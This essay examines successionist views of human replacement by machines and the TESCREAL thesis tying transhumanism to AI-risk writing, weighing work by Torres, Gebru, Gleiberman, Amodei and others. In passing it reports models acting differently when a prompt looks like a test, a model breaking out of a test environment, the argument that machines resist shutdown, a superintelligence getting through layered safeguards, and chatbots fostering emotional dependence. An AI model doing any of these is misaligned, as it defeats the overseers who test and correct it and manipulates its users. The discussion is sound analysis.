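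But even if protecting ordinary people took few resources, those in power would do it only if they cared about them at least a little. Billionaires could give a hundred dollars to every beggar they pass without noticing the loss, but most do not. Good intentions would also have to last. If there were a 1% chance in each century that posthumans stopped tolerating ordinary people, tolerance would have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Torres is right that coexistence would need strong and lasting protection, but this does not show that coexistence is impossible.

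Torres's categories also group very different events together. Suppose everyone freely chose enhancement over five centuries, until no unmodified humans were left. Our species would have ended, but nobody would have died because of it or lost the future they wanted. Consent would mean much less if people accepted enhancement only because they could not otherwise find work, and there would be no consent at all if machines killed everyone.

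### What the public thinks

No representative survey seems to have asked people directly whether machines should replace humanity. The closest evidence is a nationally representative survey of American adults, with 3,500 respondents across 2021 and 2023, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024). In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% a ban on sentient AI. Yet 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, which suggests that some people who want it banned would still grant it rights if it were built.

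Max Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) asked a more relevant question: "If superintelligence arrives, who should be in control?" But its 14,866 respondents volunteered for an online survey linked to his book, so their answers are a poor guide to public opinion.

Torres asserts that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital posthumans to take over. The surveys don't show such near-unanimity, though most people are probably opposed.

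A small minority could still matter if it included the people building the machines. Frank Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes an essay by David A. Price about "cheerful apocalyptics" in the industry. The headline is stronger than the text, which says only that some of them are fairly comfortable with the prospect. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises, an observer of Silicon Valley points out that very few people can build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs may affect decisions for everyone.

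### Safety researchers and a good enough successor

Kulveit, who works on AI safety, calls successionist ideologies "false and dangerous". He argues that we don't understand consciousness or value well enough to know what we would destroy, and that we could not undo the mistake. Most people would refuse to be replaced, so replacing them would require force or trickery. He also warns against mistaking a persuasive machine for a wise one. Some versions of ChatGPT have already led users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights, although these versions had made no obvious progress in moral philosophy.

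Even so, he doesn't reject every handover. He thinks people could become much wiser, individually and together, and that a wiser humanity might decide after long reflection to pass the world on. He objects that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then treat it as support for whatever succession would happen if nobody intervened.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on alignment, gave a gentler answer when Faggella interviewed him. The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"* summarises his view that the successor should be a wiser civilisation in which AI helps people think more clearly, an outcome that doesn't require replacing anyone.

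Other people worried about AI risk would give machines a larger role. According to Torres, *AI 2040*, a plan co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, ends with people willingly handing all power to virtuous superintelligences. Scott Alexander, who helped present the plan, has written that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would mean "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Under the plan, people would survive and might live very well, but machines would govern in their place.

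Yudkowsky is harder to classify. Torres counts him among those who favour extinction, quoting him as wondering whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. But Yudkowsky also wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. Someone can believe that a good successor is possible and still oppose every machine that anyone now knows how to build.

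## Whether the two literatures form one ideology

Torres thinks Yudkowsky and the people whose work Yudkowsky wants governments to stop all belong to one larger ideology. Torres developed this idea with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and calls the ideology TESCREAL, from the initials of seven movements and beliefs. If Torres and Gebru are right, transhumanism and AI-risk writing are branches of the same ideology.

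### The thesis and its parts

The first two letters of TESCREAL stand for transhumanism and Extropianism. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence to transform the world fairly soon. Modern cosmists look forward to merging with machines and spreading through space. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky and the site LessWrong, which tries to help people reason better. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and cost comparisons to do as much good as possible. The last letter stands for longtermism.

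Gebru and Torres published their paper in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, gives the central argument. The values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and the prejudices of that tradition remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, lists four features that the seven ideologies supposedly share:

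- common historical roots and overlapping communities
- an expectation of utopia or apocalypse
- discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ
- great influence, especially through rich supporters in the technology industry

Gebru and Torres conclude that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, though they accept that not everyone in the race believes in them.

The thesis combines several claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the movements have a common origin, that they share members and money, that they want the same future, and that they are responsible for the AI race. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others, since people who learned from the same teacher can want opposite laws.

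It is also unclear who counts as a TESCREAList. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a 2023 Truthdig article, Torres first applies the word to someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later to anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. The second definition is much broader and could include a doctor who gives to malaria charities through an effective-altruist group and worries about the climate in 2300, even if she has no wish for anyone to become posthuman. In October 2026 Torres described TESCREAL as "just a name for the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview". If the word means that, the claim that Silicon Valley has many TESCREALists follows from the definition.

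### A common origin

Transhumanism and AI-risk writing partly share an origin. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were on the Extropians' mailing list, as was Ben Goertzel, whom Truthdig credits with naming "artificial general intelligence". But Turing and Wiener had worried about intelligent machines decades earlier, without wanting to become posthuman.

Effective altruism fits the family tree less well. Torres describes it as what happened when Rationalists turned to ethics. But many of its early supporters were responding to Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should give much more to the poor.

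The link to eugenics is partly historical, since Julian Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But this connection is weaker than it sounds, because later transhumanists took little from him except the word "transhumanism".

The more recent evidence is more serious. Torres found a racist e-mail about intelligence that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' list. Bostrom has apologised, but Torres considers the apology inadequate. In his 2002 paper on existential risk, Bostrom also discussed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children and lower the species' intelligence, though he thought other developments would overtake such a slow process. Torres cites a former effective altruist's report that leaders of the movement tested a system for ranking members that deducted points for an IQ below 120 and for work on global poverty, and added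 points for work on AGI safety.

These examples show that some influential people held or tolerated ugly ideas about intelligence, but not how common such ideas are. Proposals to select embryos for IQ are eugenic in the plain sense of trying to improve heredity, even though parents would make the choice and nobody would be sterilised. But most AI safety research doesn't involve embryos.

### Members and money

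According to Jaiswal, the bundle's rich supporters include Musk, Altman, Thiel, Tallinn, Andreessen, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency billionaires Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Their money has gone to the causes of both literatures. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and co-founded two organisations that study existential risk. Altman put $180 million into a company that hopes to rejuvenate the body.

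The list identifies a social network, but these donors disagree about AI and have paid for opposing campaigns. Buterin was the main funder of the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Andreessen, who for a while described himself as a "TESCREAList" on Twitter, thinks delaying AI will kill people. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes him calling deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but was held back.

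No published survey seems to give a reliable figure for how many AI-safety researchers or effective altruists consider themselves transhumanists. The 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association covered only its own members. Müller and Bostrom found that AGI enthusiasts took brain emulation much more seriously than the most-cited AI authors did, but this is only weak evidence of an overlap with transhumanism, because someone can think emulation would work without wanting to be uploaded.

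The other evidence is mostly impressions. Ozy Brennan says in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that many people working on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* reports from its author's experience that longtermist arguments do not guide the daily decisions of people in Silicon Valley. Both pieces argue against the TESCREAL label, so they are not neutral, but Gebru and Torres also give no count of how many people in AI hold these views.

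A survey's results would also depend heavily on the question. Many researchers who would reject the word "transhumanist" might say yes if someone asked whether they would like to be healthy at 150.

### What Amodei hopes for

The writings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are good evidence that at least one laboratory leader shares some transhumanist goals. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) imagines AI compressing a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. He hopes it will cure most diseases, lengthen lives and improve people's baseline cognitive function. He also wants more "control and freedom over our own biological processes", which is close to what transhumanists call morphological freedom.

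Yet Amodei keeps his distance from futurist subcultures. He complains that discussions of radical AI futures tend to have a "sci-fi" tone, with uploaded minds and space exploration. He also dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.

He objects partly to the presentation, because he thinks the tone makes people take the claims less seriously. He adds that his objection is not that the technologies are impossible or unlikely. This supports the suspicion that a change of vocabulary can hide how much the ideas have stayed the same. But he also disagrees on substance, saying the tone brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable.

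Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026). The essay considers much longer lives, greater human intelligence and radical changes to human biology. Amodei hopes these changes will be good if people make them responsibly, but he discusses them in a section on what could go wrong even if people dealt with AI's other dangers. He fears that efforts to make people smarter might also make them unstable or hungry for power, and he finds the risks of uploading "disquieting".

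Torres reads this as a transhumanist programme in which the risks are only obstacles, because transcendence is the final goal, but Amodei does not say that. He could reasonably be called a transhumanist in the broad sense, because he wants technology to overcome ageing and perhaps other biological limits, but much medical research has the same aim. Three of the five areas that excite him most are poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning. People could make progress in all three without altering anyone's body.

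### Old friends who disagree

Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share important assumptions. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find remarkably alike because both believe in elections and free speech.

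This is the best version of the case for shared goals, but it applies much better to the field's founders than to those who came later. A researcher who tests whether a model would help someone make a virus has to believe that AI matters, but she doesn't need an opinion about settling space. Brennan notes that effective altruists often accept the arguments about dangerous AI without accepting transhumanism.

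Even committed transhumanists disagree about what to do about AI. On 9 January 2026 Max More, Anders Sandberg, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More debated the future of AI online, decades after arguing about it on the Extropians' list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the discussion from the viewpoint of a transhumanist who strongly favours AI. Max More stressed the risk of *not* using AGI, since ageing will kill everyone now alive and AGI might prevent it. Yudkowsky repeated that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war.

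Other participants preferred what engineers call the Swiss cheese model, with several layers of imperfect safeguards. If five safeguards each fail 20% of the time and the failures are independent, all five fail together only about once in 3,000 cases. But a superintelligence might look for a way through all of them, and if whatever defeats one also defeats the rest, the combined chance of failure is still 20%. Much of the disagreement depends on how independent the failures would be, and a person's feelings about becoming posthuman don't settle that.

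The four had known one another for decades, but Vita-More said they were still "not aligned." When they went over their shared history, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented the paperclip example that Bostrom made famous.

Goertzel, another veteran of the list, thinks the existential risk from AI is low. In his *Cosmist Manifesto*, he expects people to merge with technology and, if they choose, live indefinitely as uploads. Transhumanists' views on AI therefore range from Goertzel's optimism to Yudkowsky's call for a ban.

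Torres argues that accelerationists and "doomers" are two ends of one worldview. DAIR quotes Torres's judgement that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". That may be true of some of them, but a shared worldview can't explain why one person demands maximum speed and another demands a ban. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), which is also critical of AI executives, similarly finds that longtermism alone can either motivate criticism of AI on grounds of existential risk or make AGI look necessary for humanity's future.

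According to Brennan, Torres, one of transhumanism's fiercest critics, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres and one of transhumanism's best-known adherents therefore both want governments to stop much of the same work.

People who fear AI are also divided among themselves. Häggström calls Amodei's recent essay accelerationist and accuses him of caricaturing those who expect disaster. Amodei had complained that they use language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. Häggström asks how anyone could discuss Amodei's own plan for a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" without sounding like science fiction.

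### Optimism turned into talk of safety

In *Effective Altruism*, a 2023 working paper from the University of Antwerp, Mollie Gleiberman calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that transhumanists wanted respectability and got it by presenting the technologies they hoped for as dangers that responsible people should manage.

According to Gleiberman, the Extropians' hostility to government and unlimited optimism were putting people off transhumanism by the late 1990s. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly distributed. She thinks transhumanists then made two kinds of humanitarian appeal, one about saving lives and the other about preventing extinction. As an example of the first, the Singularity Institute told donors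 that a small gift towards superintelligence would do more good than almost any other, and the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey made a similar claim for curing old age. The appeal about extinction had the advantage of not sounding optimistic.

She argues that effective altruism brought the second appeal into mainstream philanthropy. Newcomers hear about malaria nets, and those who stay hear that people in the far future need help even more. She compares the emphasis on danger to an inoculation, in which people admit an idea's weaknesses to protect it from stronger attacks.

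Gleiberman has good evidence that many people who warned about these technologies still wanted them. Bostrom said in 2015 that it would be a huge tragedy if nobody ever developed machine intelligence. In 2018 Nate Soares wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. Gleiberman also lists grants from Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, including $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, about $8.3 million for rejuvenation research and about $3 million for an MIT group that maps brains.

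The grants are harder to interpret than the quotations. Brain mapping might help with uploading one day, but it also helps scientists understand disease. The list does not show what share of the foundation's money went to such work. Brennan points out that large effective-altruist funders also support charities that help people alive today.

The dates also count against the idea that the talk of danger was a tactic. Bostrom's argument about extinction began to appear in 1999, and Yudkowsky wrote about making AI friendly in 2001, both before Hughes gave his advice. It is also hard to see Yudkowsky as an undercover promoter of AI when he wants governments to bomb data centres. Soares, now his co-author, wants the same shutdown. His 2018 remark is compatible with this, because someone can hope for superintelligence eventually and still think that building it now would be fatal.

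Gleiberman is more persuasive about the effects of AI-risk warnings than about the motives behind them. She compares the warnings to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, a supposed Soviet lead that encouraged Americans to build more missiles. People who fund a laboratory because they fear careless rivals can speed up the race without meaning to. OpenAI received its grant in the name of safety, and its release of ChatGPT led other companies to build larger models. Gleiberman accepts that some of this may have been inadvertent.

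### New words and new people

She also points out that "intelligence explosion" and "AGI" replaced "singularity", and that "AI safety" replaced "Friendly AI". She thinks people dropped "singularity" to distance themselves from the fringe rhetoric of the early enthusiasts. Some people surely did care how they sounded, as Müller and Bostrom did when they worded their survey.

But a simpler explanation after 2014 is that machine-learning researchers joined the field and used the language of their own subject. In 2016 Amodei, then at Google, and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its main example is an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to clean faster. A reader could work on that problem without having heard of the Extropians.

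A field can change its character like this even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose a field has 100 people, 80 of them transhumanists, and 1,900 newcomers arrive, 5% of them transhumanists. The share of transhumanists falls from 80% to less than 9%, although the original 80 all still believe what they always did. An outsider might think the field had hidden its beliefs.

If the change in vocabulary was a disguise, the same people should have switched words while keeping their aims. If it came from recruitment, most people who use the new words should never have used the old ones. Both happened, with deliberate rewording explaining some of the founders' choices and recruitment probably explaining most of what came later. Gleiberman could fairly reply that the newcomers often depended on funders who had chosen the agenda, but that concerns the beliefs of a few donors, not those of the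 whole field.

### Responsibility for the race

Writing in Truthdig, Torres calls the TESCREAL ideologies a central reason OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build AGI. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profit, but considers the ideologies "no less integral".

This is true of how the laboratories began. DeepMind had early ties to the Singularity Institute's circle, and OpenAI's founders took warnings about superintelligence seriously. In 2010 or 2015, few ordinary investors would have funded a company whose declared aim was human-level AI. The race might well have started later without people who took the idea seriously for reasons other than profit.

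It is much less clear that the ideologies created the goal of human-level AI. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart observe in *Unsocial Intelligence* that dreams of machines that rival human intelligence have shaped AI research since it began. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, written 33 years before the first issue of *Extropy*, gave the field its name and already assumed that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence.

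The ideologies also do not seem necessary to keep the race going, because a board of directors with no transhumanists on it could find the commercial and competitive reasons sufficient. Amodei thinks AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and that if one company stopped, others would build the same systems almost as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, he expects authoritarian governments to continue.

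Amodei goes too far, though, when he writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. That claim would excuse everyone who has worked on it, including him. It is also hard to reconcile with his proposal to deny authoritarian countries the chips they need, which assumes that governments can delay AI by several years. Gleiberman noticed a similar tension in earlier writing, where people who call a technology inevitable also worry that society might fail to develop it. That worry makes sense only if society has a choice.

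*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* describes how companies and investors present AGI as an ethical duty, either to reduce existential risk or to transform civilisation. OpenAI says it wants AGI to amplify humanity while the company deals with "massive risks". Such language may be sincere, but a company that cared only about money would have good reason to use it too, so it is weak evidence of how much ideology matters inside the company. Gebru and Torres's complaint that talk of safety helps companies avoid responsibility for present harms could be correct whether or not the language is sincere.

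### Where an idea came from and whether it is true

Some critics think the history discredits concern about AI alignment. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers have traced all worries about alignment to eugenics, and that others believe the influence of the TESCREAL ideologies undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research.

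An argument can have a disreputable source and still be correct. The source's motives are a reason to seek a second opinion, but they no longer matter once the claim has been tested independently. Whether a model breaks out of a closed test environment does not depend on what Huxley thought about heredity, and Omohundro's argument that most goals give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off has to be judged on its premises.

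Origins matter more where nobody can take such a measurement. Experts rely largely on judgement to estimate the chance of extinction from AI, and people who have spent twenty years thinking about superintelligence may have come to find it more plausible than it is. Origins also help reveal hidden values, so Cremer and Kemp were right to ask whose hopes the definition of existential risk contained. And if a handful of like-minded donors decide which dangers researchers study, other dangers may get too little attention even if everything the researchers say is true.

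Yudkowsky's history could also count slightly in his favour. He badly wanted superintelligence and had founded an organisation to build it, so he had a strong motive to believe it would turn out well. People are usually more credible when they reach a conclusion they did not want. But Torres points out that many in these communities see themselves as saving the world, and believing in a great danger is flattering to anyone who claims to know how to avert it.

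The same standard should apply to the critics. Brennan argues that Torres's objections come from rejecting technological progress completely, citing an earlier call to slow or halt innovation. Brennan makes a strong case that people would die if innovation halted, including premature babies who need ventilators. But this doesn't show that Torres is wrong about the history of AI, any more than Huxley's support for eugenics shows that AI is safe.

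Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. They say engineers can test a system with a specific purpose but cannot properly test an undefined one such as AGI, according to the part of their abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. An engineer knows roughly what loads a bridge must carry, but nobody can list everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do. Safety researchers can reply that they test for particular dangers, such as help with weapons or resistance to shutdown. But some models already behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, which strengthens Gebru and Torres's argument. Many AI-risk writers, including some transhumanists, would agree with them on this point.
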